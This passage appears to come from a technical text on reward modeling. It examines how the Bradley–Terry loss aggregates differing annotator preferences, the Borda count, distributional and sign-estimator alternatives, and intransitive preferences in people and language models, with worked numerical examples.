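Style control and most of the corrected reward models estimate a single effect of length for everyone. But people differ in how much they care about length, as PRISM's participants did, and they can also differ over accuracy, tone and every other attribute. A reward model has to combine their judgments into one score. The Bradley–Terry loss determines how they are combined, and few developers chose that method deliberately.

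### Three reasons for a split vote

Annotators who choose different responses may have made random errors. People hurry, get tired, or find a choice so close that they could go either way. To measure this, researchers have to ask the same person twice. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about users, had ten participants repeat their judgments after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. Slight preferences were so inconsistent that the researchers tested their models only on pairs in which a participant had called one response much better.

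Annotators may also disagree about facts. One may notice a wrong date that another misses, although both would mark the response down for it. In the study by Hosking and colleagues, the crowdworkers who missed errors in assertive responses might have voted differently if someone had pointed the errors out.

Heterogeneity differs from both because the annotators see the same qualities and judge consistently, but choose differently because they weight those qualities differently. In an unusually clear example from *JudgeProfile*, all seven people agreed that one response was more cautiously qualified and the other more direct, but two preferred the first overall and five preferred the second. Even this doesn't prove that their weights differed, because the responses may also have differed in ways that nobody asked about.

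More votes average out random error, and careful checking can settle facts. Neither removes heterogeneity.

### Differences between real annotators

For *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven students of English and psychology read 60 pairs of short stories. In each pair, a reasoning model such as GPT-5 wrote one story and a non-reasoning model such as GPT-4o wrote the other. The students chose the better story overall and on five qualities: authenticity, empathy, engagement, emotional effect and narrative complexity. Their agreement was 0.070 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

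Random error alone can't explain this. One reader preferred the reasoning model's story in 36.7% of pairs and another in 80%. If every reader had had the average 55.2% chance of choosing it, their shares would typically have been within about 6 points of that average. These two were 19 and 25 points away.

The researchers think the readers weighted the five qualities differently. That's plausible, but 60 votes per person is little data for estimating five weights, and the readers also disagreed about which story had more of each quality. The halo effect could also distort the estimated weights if readers marked the story they liked better as more authentic and more engaging.

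The researchers had tuned a language-model judge to match average human ratings of earlier stories. It picked the reasoning model's story in 98.3% of pairs, so its choices reflected almost none of this disagreement.

Annotators show stable personal habits in other kinds of judgment too. In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) studied four annotators who decided whether one sentence followed from another and explained each decision. A classifier identified the annotator from a single label and explanation 57.3% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Its accuracy rose to 96.4% when the researchers averaged 50 annotations by the same person. Some of these habits concern wording, such as the length of an explanation, so the figures don't measure differences in how annotators weight qualities. But they suggest that a developer needs many judgments from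 each person to see what is particular to them.

### One set of weights for everybody

Anna scores response P 0.4 above Q, and Ben scores Q 1.55 above P. If they vote equally often, P wins about 39% of their pooled votes, and fitting Bradley–Terry to those votes puts Q 0.46 ahead. This is smaller than Q's average lead across the two annotators, which is 0.575.

Pooling can also hide strong preferences. Suppose that one standard deviation of extra length adds 1 to the log odds that a response is preferred for half the annotators and subtracts 1 for the other half. Pooled votes then split evenly whatever the difference in length, so the fitted weight of length is zero even though every annotator cares about it.

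In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) call the person a pooled model represents a "mythical" user. They measure what real users lose when a model serves that user by comparing average utility, or how much people value the responses. Their measure is the ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility real users get.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) points out that pooled votes may not follow the Bradley–Terry model even when each individual's votes do. Suppose half the annotators ignore accuracy and the other half add 4 to a response's score for each unit of accuracy. Three responses differ only in accuracy, with 2, 1 and 0 units. The first beats the second in 74% of pooled votes, and the second beats the third in 74%. From these results, Bradley–Terry predicts that the first beats the third 89% of the time, but the true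 figure is 75%, because the annotators who ignore accuracy still vote at random. Pooled votes can also form cycles when no individual's votes do.

### Why fitted scores follow the Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a vote but isn't part of the reward model's input, including the annotator's identity, the criterion they used and passing errors of judgment.

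Their example is a chatbot that helps high-school students apply to college. Its developer asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most users come from richer families and prefer other content, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less. This is slightly better for most users but much worse for those who need the money.

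Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley–Terry ranks responses by a voting rule called the Borda count. A response's Borda count is its average chance of winning against the other responses. The theorem assumes unlimited votes, equally many comparisons of every pair, and a model that can give each response any score. The reason is fairly simple. At the best fit, without any penalty on large scores, the predicted wins of each response $a$ add up to its observed wins:

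$$\sum_{c \neq a} \sigma(r_a - r_c) = \sum_{c \neq a} p(a,c),$$

where $p(a,c)$ is the share of votes that $a$ wins against $c$. The left side increases with $r_a$, so a response that wins more votes in total must get a higher score.

Suppose 60% of annotators give three responses one set of marks out of ten, the other 40% give them a different set, and everyone votes for the response they marked higher.

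| | Marks from the 60% | Marks from the 40% | Average mark | Average share of votes won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 2 | 6.2 | 60% |
| B | 4 | 6 | 4.8 | 70% |
| C | 3 | 5 | 3.8 | 20% |

A has the highest average mark and wins 60% of votes against each of the others. B loses to A but beats C every time, so B has the highest Borda count. Bradley–Terry scores B about 0.31 above A and predicts that B wins 58% of votes between them, but B actually wins 40%. Without C, A would come first. The fitted ranking of two responses can therefore depend on which other responses a developer included.

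Now suppose that the first group's marks for A, B and C are 6, 5 and 1, and the second group's are 1, 9 and 5. The votes stay the same, but B now has the highest average mark, 6.6 against 4.0 for A. No procedure could determine from these votes whether A or B has the higher average. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that this limit applies generally to comparison data with hidden context.

The Borda count is also the average percentile at which annotators rank a response among all the responses. An annotator who finds a response slightly better than the rest raises its count as much as one who finds it ten times better, which is why the low-income students lose out. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that ignoring the strength of preferences can be a safeguard, because catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

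The Borda count also gives annotators a reason to lie. If the 60% in the table pretended to prefer C to B, B's average share would fall to 40% and A would come first. Paid annotators have little to gain from this, but an organised group of users might have more.

Random error does less harm than differences in weights. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, the fitted ranking matches the ranking by average utility if annotators' deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every response. Careless errors may come close to meeting that condition. Differences in weights usually don't, because someone who especially values thoroughness deviates from the average most on very thorough or very thin responses.

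The theorem is an idealisation, because preference datasets rarely compare every pair of responses to a prompt, and a reward model can't score each response freely when it has to generalise across prompts. The exact Borda ranking may therefore not appear in practice, but votes still contain too little information to recover the average.

### Reward models that estimate a spread

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, in which the reward model estimates a range of scores for each response. One version outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$ and assumes a normal distribution. The chance that $a$ beats $b$ is then

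$$P(a \succ b) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{s_a^2 + s_b^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The other version estimates a probability for each of several evenly spaced scores. In both, a large spread is a sign that something outside the model's input affects how people judge the response.

They tested this on HH-RLHF. Annotators had judged half the pairs by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness, but the reward model had no labels showing which was which. The researchers measured how much of the variation in scores came from differences between responses rather than from the spread of scores for each response. In the normal version, this share was 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and 0.53 for both together, so the method had detected the mixture.

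They then used pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. Each pair had one safe response and one harmful one. The cautious versions in the table rank each response by the lowest 1% of its estimated range instead of the middle.

| Reward model | Training data | Prefers the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
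| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Normal, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Several scores, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from the caution, because without it the two distributional models ranked the harmful response first slightly more often than the standard model did, in 30.5% and 32.1% of cases. The experiment tested only which response the reward models ranked first, not what a language model trained with them would write.

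Caution makes sense when a response is very helpful by one criterion and dangerous by another, but it wouldn't help the low-income students. If most users mildly dislike reading about the grant and a few benefit greatly, the low end of the range reflects the mild dislike, so the cautious model would still leave the grant out. A developer can use the spread to decide where to look, but somebody still has to find out who disagrees and why. The spread also includes random error, so a large spread isn't in itself evidence of different weights.

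### Strong preferences count for less

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, ask how far the usual Bradley–Terry fit is from the population's average utility. In their simplest example, users choose between an option and an alternative with a utility of zero. Suppose that 70% of users prefer the option by 1 unit and 30% oppose it by 3. The average utility of the option is

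$$0.7 \times 1 - 0.3 \times 3 = -0.2,$$

so on average people are better off without it. But each user votes with some randomness, according to the Bradley–Terry formula, and the option's share of the votes is

$$0.7\,\sigma(1) + 0.3\,\sigma(-3) = 0.7 \times 0.731 + 0.3 \times 0.047 \approx 52.6\%.$$

The fitted score is therefore about +0.10, and a model trained on it would favour the option. Other strengths of preference give these results:

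| The 70% prefer it by | The 30% oppose it by | Average utility | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | −0.2 | 52.6% |
| 1 | 30 | −8.3 | 51.2% |
| 0.1 | 3 | −0.83 | 38.2% |

In the second row, the minority opposes the option ten times as strongly, but the option still wins. The minority were already voting against it 95% of the time, so their votes could hardly change.

Aouad and colleagues derive a general formula for the case in which each user has a list of weights $\beta$ and the differences $X$ between paired responses follow a normal distribution centred on zero. The fitted weights are then proportional to

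$$\mathbb{E}_\beta\big[\,w(\beta)\,\beta\,\big], \qquad w(\beta) = \mathbb{E}_X\big[\sigma'(X^\top\beta)\big].$$

The derivative $\sigma'$ equals $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the user's chance of choosing the first response. It is 0.25 for an undecided user and about 0.05 for one who is 95% sure. The usual estimator therefore gives less weight to users with strong, consistent preferences than to users who waver.

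Confident users have more influence than hesitant ones, but far less than in proportion to the strength of their preferences. The factor $w(\beta)$ falls towards zero as $\beta$ grows, but it multiplies $\beta$, and the product levels off. If $X$ has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, a user whose weights have an overall size of 1 contributes about 0.21, compared with 0.34 for a size of 3 and 0.39 for a size of 10, and nobody contributes more than 0.40. Aouad and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that the most confident users are ignored in the limit.

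This can create a length bias that the population doesn't have on average. One of the paper's counterexamples has two equally large groups and two attributes, which we can think of as accuracy and length. The usual estimator's weights below come from the formula and are scaled so that accuracy has a weight of 1.

| | Accuracy | Length |
|---|---|---|
| First group | 2 | −1 |
| Second group | 0 | 1 |
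| Average of the two groups | 1 | 0 |
| Usual estimator | 1 | 0.23 |

The first group has stronger preferences overall, so the estimator discounts its dislike of length more than the second group's liking for it. The resulting reward model scores longer answers higher, even though the two groups' weights for length average to zero.

### The sign estimator

The remedy that Aouad and colleagues propose changes only the loss function. The sign estimator looks for scores that contradict as few votes as possible:

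$$\min_r\; P\big(r(x,y_w) < r(x,y_l)\big).$$

In the example with responses A, B and C, it ranks A first. Putting A above B contradicts the 40% of A-versus-B votes that B won, while the opposite order contradicts 60%. B's unanimous win over C doesn't affect this choice, because both orders put B above C. In practice the researchers replace the yes-or-no count with a smooth approximation, since ordinary training needs a loss that changes gradually.

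The method relies on symmetry, meaning that for every user who values a response more than the average by some amount, another values it less by the same amount. The majority then always prefers the response with the higher average utility, so following the majority on each pair matches the average. Economists often assume that people's weights follow a normal distribution, which is symmetric. The two groups that differ over accuracy and length are also symmetric, and for them the sign estimator correctly gives length a weight of zero.

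The 70–30 example is asymmetric, with the majority 1.2 units above the average of −0.2 and the minority 2.8 below it. Since the option wins 52.6% of votes, the sign estimator ranks it above the alternative, just as the usual estimator does. A different loss function couldn't fix this, because the option would also win 52.6% of votes if every user preferred it by 0.10, and then choosing it would be right.

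Aouad and colleagues tested the sign estimator on 200 simulated users, each a persona based on a real person's answers to about 500 survey questions. GPT-4o-mini estimated how likely each persona was to prefer one response to another in 43,834 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data. The researchers used these probabilities to calculate weights for each persona and for the population average. Then they generated votes and checked how well each method recovered the average.

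With 200,000 votes, the angle between the estimated and true average weights was about 63° for the usual estimator and 41° for the sign estimator. An angle of 0° would mean that the weights had the right proportions, and 90° that the estimate was unrelated to the truth. The wrong response got the higher estimated score in about 12% of pairs with the usual estimator and 8% with the sign estimator. The personas' weights weren't symmetric, so the sign estimator can help even when its symmetry assumption doesn't hold exactly.

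The change in angle makes the improvement in choices look larger than it was. If responses differed equally in all directions, an error of 63° would reverse 35% of preferences. The actual share was 12%, so much of the error must have been in weights that rarely affect a choice. Aouad and colleagues also say wrong preferences fell by roughly 40%, but the detailed figures show a fall from 11.60% to 8.21%, which is a reduction of 29%.

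The simulated users were also rather alike, as two personas' chances of preferring a response differed by only 10 percentage points on average. When the researchers multiplied the variance of the weights by twelve, the error rates rose to 18.2% for the usual estimator and 11.2% for the sign estimator. Real annotators might differ more than the personas and in less symmetric ways, and nobody can calculate their true average weights to check the result.

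### Whether average utility is the right target

These results count as failures only if a reward model should reflect average utility. Aouad and colleagues defend that target with a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Harsanyi showed that society must rank risky prospects by the sum of individual utilities if individuals and society both rank those prospects consistently, society treats everyone alike, and society is indifferent between two prospects whenever every individual is. The researchers acknowledge that their own utilities describe definite outcomes, not risky prospects.

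A bigger difficulty is that votes measure how consistently a person chooses, not how much they have at stake. Under Bradley–Terry, someone who always picks the longer response without reading it has a huge utility for length, while someone who reads both carefully and finds them equally good has almost none. Averaging utilities gives the first person more influence. Discounting confident annotators is therefore a fault when their confidence reflects a real need, as with the low-income students, but may be an advantage when their confidence reflects a crude rule of thumb.

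The usual estimator also doesn't give every person an equal say, which would be another defensible target. In the third row of the table, 70% of users prefer the option, but it still loses because their preference is so weak that they vote almost at random. The fitted score falls somewhere between counting people and adding up utilities, and it can change with the other responses in the dataset, so it's hard to see why anyone would choose it as a target.

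A developer might instead want to protect whoever is worst off, and so score each response by the lowest score anyone gives it. P gets 7.2 from Anna and 5.85 from Ben, and Q gets 6.8 and 7.4, so Q wins by 6.8 to 5.85. But votes don't determine the level of a person's scores. If we add 3 to both of Ben's scores, he votes as before, yet P now wins by 7.2 to 6.8. Q's average is still higher by 0.575. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* proves that, in general, only a weighted sum of individual rewards leads to the same best model for every set of rewards consistent with the votes.

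Protecting the worst off may still be right, but the developer needs information beyond votes to do it. A weighted sum also leaves open how much each person should count. Equal weights are the obvious choice for a general chatbot, but a developer of a medical assistant might reasonably give doctors more weight on accuracy and patients more weight on clarity.

### What single anonymous votes cannot show

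Developers often pool votes without recording who cast them. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, work out what developers can learn from such data. Suppose two responses each get half the votes. Everybody may be choosing at random, or half the annotators may always prefer the first response and half the second. Or everybody may consider the responses equal but have to pick one because the interface requires it. All three populations produce the same split, so developers can't tell them apart by collecting more pooled votes.

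However, developers need to handle them differently, by averaging out random error, personalising for lasting disagreement, and adding a "no preference" button or asking a better question for hidden ties.

Asking the same person twice separates lasting disagreement from the rest. Saravanan and colleagues define $\tau$ as the amount of lasting disagreement on a pair, from 0 to 1, and prove that

$$D_{\text{different}} - D_{\text{same}} = \frac{\tau}{2}.$$

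Here $D_{\text{different}}$ is how often two different annotators disagree, and $D_{\text{same}}$ is how often one annotator contradicts their own earlier vote. If everybody chooses at random, both are 50% and $\tau$ is 0. If the annotators are split evenly into two groups with firm, opposite preferences, different people disagree half the time but nobody contradicts themselves, so $\tau$ is 1. The participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* contradicted themselves 32% of the time. To use an invented figure, if different people had disagreed on half of those comparisons, $\tau$ would be 0.36.

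The formula assumes that a person's two votes are independent apart from their lasting preferences. People who remember their first answer may repeat it out of habit, which would make random choices look like firm opinions. Repeated votes also can't reveal hidden ties. That requires an option to abstain or declare a tie. Saravanan and colleagues support their results with proofs and synthetic data, so we don't yet know how much of the disagreement in real preference data is lasting.

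The same problem affects weights, since opposite preferences about length can cancel out in pooled votes. Raheja and Pochhi report that pairwise votes can't identify types of annotators and that rankings of at least three responses are necessary. A ranking helps because it contains several comparisons by the same person. Several votes linked to the same annotator can provide similar information, so the requirement for rankings makes most sense when each person votes only once.

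But a few votes per person may not be enough. Aouad and colleagues also tried using identifiers to sort the simulated users into groups and fitting a separate reward model to each group. Each user had voted on five pairs. Two groups worked better than one, but results got worse with three or five, and the sign estimator, which doesn't use identifiers, did better than all of them. Estimating separate weights for every annotator, for example on features an algorithm discovers in the responses, needs even more data.

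### When people judge answers to their own questions

On many platforms, people vote on answers to their own questions, so their aims can be a confounder. For example, if medical experts ask most of the questions about niche medical topics and prefer answers with jargon, a reward model trained on their votes could learn to prefer jargon in answers about those topics. The votes don't show whether this preference comes from the topic or from the people who usually ask about it. A patient who asks about a rare disease might then get an answer they can't follow.

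Kobalczyk and van der Schaar distinguish this confounding from heterogeneity. If researchers assigned questions at random, experts and patients could still want different answers, but their aims would no longer determine which answers they saw. Researchers could then measure the heterogeneity without the confounding.

The researchers simulated the problem with a version of HH-RLHF in which every pair had one label for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. Each simulated user cared about only one of the two. In the original data, the aim always matches the type of prompt, with helpfulness for ordinary requests and harmlessness for prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. The researchers varied how often the user's aim matched the prompt type, then tested reward models on both matched and mismatched cases. In a mismatched case, a user might want a helpful answer to a prompt meant to provoke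 a harmful one.

When each user's aim always matched the prompt type in training, all three model designs did well on new matched cases but were right less than 55% of the time on mismatched ones, where guessing would score 50%. The models were given each user's aim, but the training data included no examples of a person with one aim judging the other type of prompt, so the models had no way to learn what such a person would choose.

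All three designs became more accurate when training included more mismatched cases. Two of them gave each aim its own output, and one of those also discouraged the model from encoding the type of prompt. Both did better than the simplest design when aims and prompt types overlapped somewhat, but no design made up for a complete lack of overlap.

Developers face a harder version of the problem because real users' aims are rarely recorded. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest asking users to explain their preferences or inferring their aims from earlier conversations. Explanations have the weakness seen in PRISM. Assigning some questions to annotators at random would be more informative, although annotators may not know what the person who asked the question needed.

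## Intransitive judgments

Judgments are intransitive when answer A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, so no ranking from best to worst fits them. If there are several votes on each pair, one answer beats another if it wins more than half of them. Intransitivity is different from disagreement between groups. Medical experts and patients may want different answers to the same question, but each of them could presumably rank a set of answers from best to worst.

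A cycle can come from the rule one person uses to choose, from majority voting among people who are each consistent, or from careless votes that happen to form a cycle. A developer would want to respond differently to each, but it's often impossible to tell from the votes which one produced the cycle.

### One table, two kinds of cycle

The same nine numbers can produce a cycle in two ways.

| | First column | Second column | Third column |
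|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Suppose first that the columns are scores for accuracy, thoroughness and presentation, and that one judge picks whichever response is better on more of them. A beats B on accuracy and thoroughness, B beats C on accuracy and presentation, and C beats A on thoroughness and presentation. The judge's preferences form a cycle even though the judge applies the same rule every time.

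Suppose the columns represent three annotators, who each give 3 to their favourite response and 1 to their least favourite. The first annotator ranks the responses A, B, C, the second C, A, B, and the third B, C, A. No annotator's preferences contain a cycle, but A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one. This is a Condorcet cycle, named after the eighteenth-century mathematician who formalised the problem. According to *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026), Ramon Llull had already noticed it in the thirteenth century while writing about church elections.

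With one anonymous vote per pair, both cases can produce the same votes. A researcher would have to ask the same person about all three pairs to tell them apart.

### Why a score can't reproduce a cycle

If we give the three columns fixed weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, A's total is 2.3, B's is 1.9 and C's is 1.8. This gets two comparisons right but puts A above C, although C beats A. Other weights may get a different comparison wrong, but no weights get all three right, because

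$$(r_A - r_B) + (r_B - r_C) + (r_C - r_A) = 0,$$

and three positive numbers can't add up to zero.

The argument applies to any score that depends on one response at a time, including the score of a judge like Clara, who vetoes inaccurate responses. It doesn't apply to a judge who counts the better attributes, because counting ignores the size of each difference. C is two points worse than A on accuracy and one point better on each of the other two attributes, but the judge counts this as a 2–1 win for C. How much an attribute helps a response therefore depends on which other response the judge compares it with.

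*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long et al., 2025) proves that a reward model can always give the higher score to the response the majority prefers if and only if the majority preferences contain no Condorcet cycle. The Bradley–Terry model also has to predict the size of each majority, which is harder.

### Weak and strong stochastic transitivity

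Researchers use two conditions to describe transitivity in judgments that vary from one vote to the next. Let $p_{AB}$ be the chance that A wins a vote against B, and suppose that $p_{AB}$ and $p_{BC}$ are both at least ½. Weak stochastic transitivity then requires

$$p_{AC} \ge \tfrac{1}{2},$$

and strong stochastic transitivity requires

$$p_{AC} \ge \max(p_{AB},\, p_{BC}).$$

If A wins 80% of votes against B and B wins 70% against C, the strong condition requires A to win at least 80% against C. If A wins only 60% against C, there is no cycle, and the ranking A, B, C is still correct. But a model can't produce these percentages if it gives each option a fixed score and the chance of winning increases with the difference between scores. The gap between A and C would be larger than the gap between A and B, so A would have to win more than 80% of votes against C. A violation of the strong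 condition is evidence against a single score even when nobody's preferences are circular.

Votes can satisfy the strong condition without fitting Bradley–Terry. In the earlier example where half the annotators ignored accuracy, the pooled votes satisfied the condition, but Bradley–Terry overestimated one of the win rates.

### How often chance produces a cycle

Careless votes produce more cycles than one might expect. If a judge flips a coin for each of three pairs, two of the eight possible outcomes are cycles, so a quarter of the triples will look intransitive. A judge with a definite ranking of A, B, C who picks the better response 80% of the time will produce a cycle in

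$$0.8 \times 0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.2 \times 0.2 \times 0.8 = 16\%$$

of triples. This is a realistic level of reliability. Someone who is right 80% of the time repeats an earlier choice 68% of the time, exactly the rate among the ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*.

A raw count of cycles is therefore weak evidence. Tripathi and colleagues had two Llama 3 models judge responses from UltraFeedback and counted how often each preferred A to B and B to C but not A to C. The rate was 10.8% of samples for the 8-billion-parameter model and 7.6% for the 70-billion-parameter one. Both are below the 16% that a judge with 80% reliability would produce by chance. Language models make different kinds of errors from people, so the comparison is loose, but these counts don't show that the judges followed a circular rule.

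### Tversky's threshold rule

The classic evidence that one person can have circular preferences comes from the psychologist Amos Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969). Tversky described people who compare options on the most important attribute first, and decide on the second attribute if the difference is below some threshold.

For AI responses, the first attribute could be accuracy and the second presentation. Take a judge who ignores a one-point difference in accuracy.

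| | Accuracy | Presentation |
|---|---|---|
| X | 9 | 5 |
| Y | 8 | 6 |
| Z | 7 | 7 |

The judge prefers Y to X and Z to Y because the accuracy marks in each pair are close, so it decides on presentation. The accuracy gap between X and Z is two points, so it prefers X to Z.

Developers could unintentionally encourage this kind of judging. NVIDIA's guidelines for HelpSteer2-Preference ranked four priorities, and a score can reproduce choices that follow such a ranking strictly. But if annotators treat small differences in correctness as ties, their choices can form a cycle, which no score can reproduce.

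Tversky tested the rule with five gambles:

| Chance of winning | Prize | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|
| 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

The participants saw the chance of winning as a shaded part of a circle, without numbers, so neighbouring gambles looked about equally likely to pay out. They saw the prizes as printed amounts and chose between each pair of gambles 20 times. Most tended to choose the larger prize when the gambles were neighbours and the better odds when they were far apart, as the rule predicts.

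However, Tversky had picked these eight participants from a group of 18 because their choices in a first session tended toward intransitivity. He designed the experiment to show that such cycles can occur, and it provides little evidence of how common they are.

### Changing one's mind between votes

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober reply in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011) that a person's choices can be cyclic on average even if their preferences never are. Someone may have a transitive ranking on every trial but change it between trials. If we read the three columns of the first table as one person's rankings on three days, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each on two of the three days. This violates weak stochastic transitivity, although the person never holds a circular preference.

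Their explanation does have limits. Any single ranking can agree with at most two of the statements "A beats B", "B beats C" and "C beats A", so a mixture of rankings must satisfy

$$p_{AB} + p_{BC} + p_{CA} \le 2.$$

Changing rankings can explain three win rates that form a cycle only if the rates add up to 2 or less. They could therefore explain three win rates of 60%, which add up to 1.8, but not three of 75%, which add up to 2.25. Regenwetter and colleagues reanalyzed Tversky's data and data from more than 20 other studies, and found that many of the results were consistent with transitive preferences that vary.

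Although these results are consistent with varying preferences, a judge who follows Tversky's threshold rule and makes frequent mistakes could also end up at 60% on all three pairs. A fixed score can't reproduce those averages under either explanation, so the choice between them matters more for what to do next. If an annotator's ranking changes with their mood or with how they read the prompt, a developer might find out what changes it, whereas a threshold rule would produce the same cycle however well the developer understood the context.

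### Cycles constructed from UltraFeedback

Papers on language models often assume that human preferences can be intransitive. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) and *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) both cite Tversky to support this. The preference cycles that the two papers themselves report come from UltraFeedback's separate ratings for following instructions, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness.

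Zhang and colleagues built these cycles by changing the criterion between comparisons. In their example, A beats B on honesty, B beats C on helpfulness, and C beats A on honesty. Anyone who judged only by honesty would rank the responses C, A, B. The cycle appears because the researchers used helpfulness for one of the three comparisons, and they didn't ask anyone to compare the responses overall.

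Zhang and colleagues made four datasets of 216 to 363 examples each and trained two kinds of preference model on them. The Bradley–Terry models predicted between 50.0% and 62.9% of preferences correctly, and their proposed alternative predicted 100%. They describe the Bradley–Terry results as similar to random guessing. But a single score can get at most two of the three comparisons in a cycle of three right, or 66.7%, so three of the four Bradley–Terry models came close to the best result a score can achieve. The experiment tests which preferences a model can represent, so it can't show how often people's preferences form cycles.

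They also present examples from UltraFeedback as cycles that don't depend on a change of criterion. But each response has a fixed rating on each criterion, so a cycle requires a rule for combining the ratings, such as choosing the response that is better on more criteria. The ratings don't show whether anyone uses that rule.

Few studies seem to have directly measured cycles in one person's judgments of AI responses, and none of the work described here does. Common ways of collecting preferences make such cycles hard to measure. The labelers for InstructGPT ranked several responses at once, and a ranking can't contain a cycle, even if the labeler's judgments of each pair would have formed one. Datasets with a single pair per prompt can't reveal cycles either. In a suitable study, the same people would judge all three pairs from each set of three responses, then repeat the comparisons some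 weeks later. The researchers would compare the number of cycles with the number expected from inconsistency alone.

### Intransitive choices by language models

The evidence about language models' own choices is better. Chawla and colleagues repeatedly asked seven open-weight models to choose between two items from sets of 50. Depending on the task, the models picked the funnier joke, the person a runaway car should hit, the larger US city, or the isotope with the longer half-life. None of the tasks compared AI responses.

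For every triple, ordered by how often each item won overall, the researchers measured how far the choices fell short of strong stochastic transitivity:

$$\max\big(0,\; \max(p_{ij}, p_{jk}) - p_{ik}\big).$$

They compared the average shortfall with that in simulated data, where a single ordering plus random error determined every choice. The real shortfall was larger in nearly all cases, and it stayed larger when they fixed the prompt wording and option order. Some violations were complete cycles. For example, GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete before a male executive, the executive before an old woman, and the old woman before the athlete.

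The effect varied greatly in size. With wording and order fixed, the average shortfall for OLMo 3 7B on the moral dilemmas was typically 9 percentage points above what random error would produce. For Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations, the excess was only 0.02 points. Chawla and colleagues conclude that no single ordering with independent noise can explain the results. However, their simulation relies on an approximation that works best when the items' underlying scores are close together, which is a reason for caution about the smallest effects.

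They propose that a language model has several consistent orderings and draws on a different one each time, similar to the explanation Regenwetter and colleagues give for people. In most cases, a statistical model with up to five orderings predicted held-out choices at least as well as one with a single ordering. The improvement was largest for half-lives and moral dilemmas, with little or no gain for jokes and city populations.

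These orderings don't have to reflect different values. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third among the 50 cities in two of its orderings and 41st in its main one. Denver is the nineteenth-largest US city, so the model was confused about a fact. Triples that included Denver violated strong stochastic transitivity 13.8% of the time, compared with 5.7% across the dataset. If a language-model judge cycles over responses, it may have inconsistent knowledge rather than competing standards. The researchers acknowledge that correlated errors could look like several orderings, and that they have no independent evidence that the orderings exist inside the model.

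They fitted the same statistical model to human votes from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about self-driving cars. The main ordering, with a weight of 59%, favored children and pregnant women, while a second, with 26%, favored doctors, executives and other high-status people. The votes come from a large crowd, so different people may hold different orderings. They report transitivity tests only for the language models, so the human result shows disagreement but not necessarily cycles.

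### How likely majority cycles are

Disagreement among labelers makes Condorcet cycles possible, and Liu and colleagues calculate how likely they are. In their simplest case, at least three labelers each rank all the responses completely at random. The chance of at least one cycle then approaches 100% exponentially fast as the number of responses grows.

We can see why with three labelers. They can rank three responses in $6^3 = 216$ ways, of which 12 produce a cycle, or about 5.6%. With $n$ responses, there are about $n/3$ separate triples, and each has its own chance of a cycle. The probability of avoiding all of them is therefore at most

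$$\left(\tfrac{17}{18}\right)^{n/3},$$

which is about 0.3% for 300 responses.

But if rankings are random, a correct answer is as likely to come last as a nonsensical one. Liu and colleagues extend the result to labelers who favour some rankings over others, but they still assume a distribution of rankings rather than measuring one. Real annotators often agree that some responses are bad, which reduces the number of cycles. And although a single cycle among 300 responses rules out a perfect reward model, a score could still be right about nearly every pair.

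### Vectors instead of scores

If cycles do matter, one option is to train a model that reads both responses together and predicts the winner. It can represent any pattern of preferences, but comparing 64 responses with each other takes 2,016 predictions, whereas a reward model needs only 64 scores. Zhang and colleagues propose a compromise, the General Preference embedding Model, which processes each response once and represents it as a vector, or list of numbers. In the simplest version, each response has two numbers, $a$ and $b$, and the log odds that response $i$ beats response $j$ are

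$$s_{ij} = a_i b_j - b_i a_j.$$

Swapping the responses reverses the sign, so it doesn't matter which comes first. If $b$ is 1 for every response, the formula reduces to $a_i - a_j$, which is the Bradley–Terry model.

When both numbers can vary, the model can represent a cycle. If the responses are points on a circle with a radius of 1, the formula gives the sine of the angle from the first response to the second. If A, B and C are 120 degrees apart, each has log odds of 0.87 of beating the next, which is a probability of 70%. Longer vectors combine several such circles, and with enough circles the model can represent any set of pairwise preferences.

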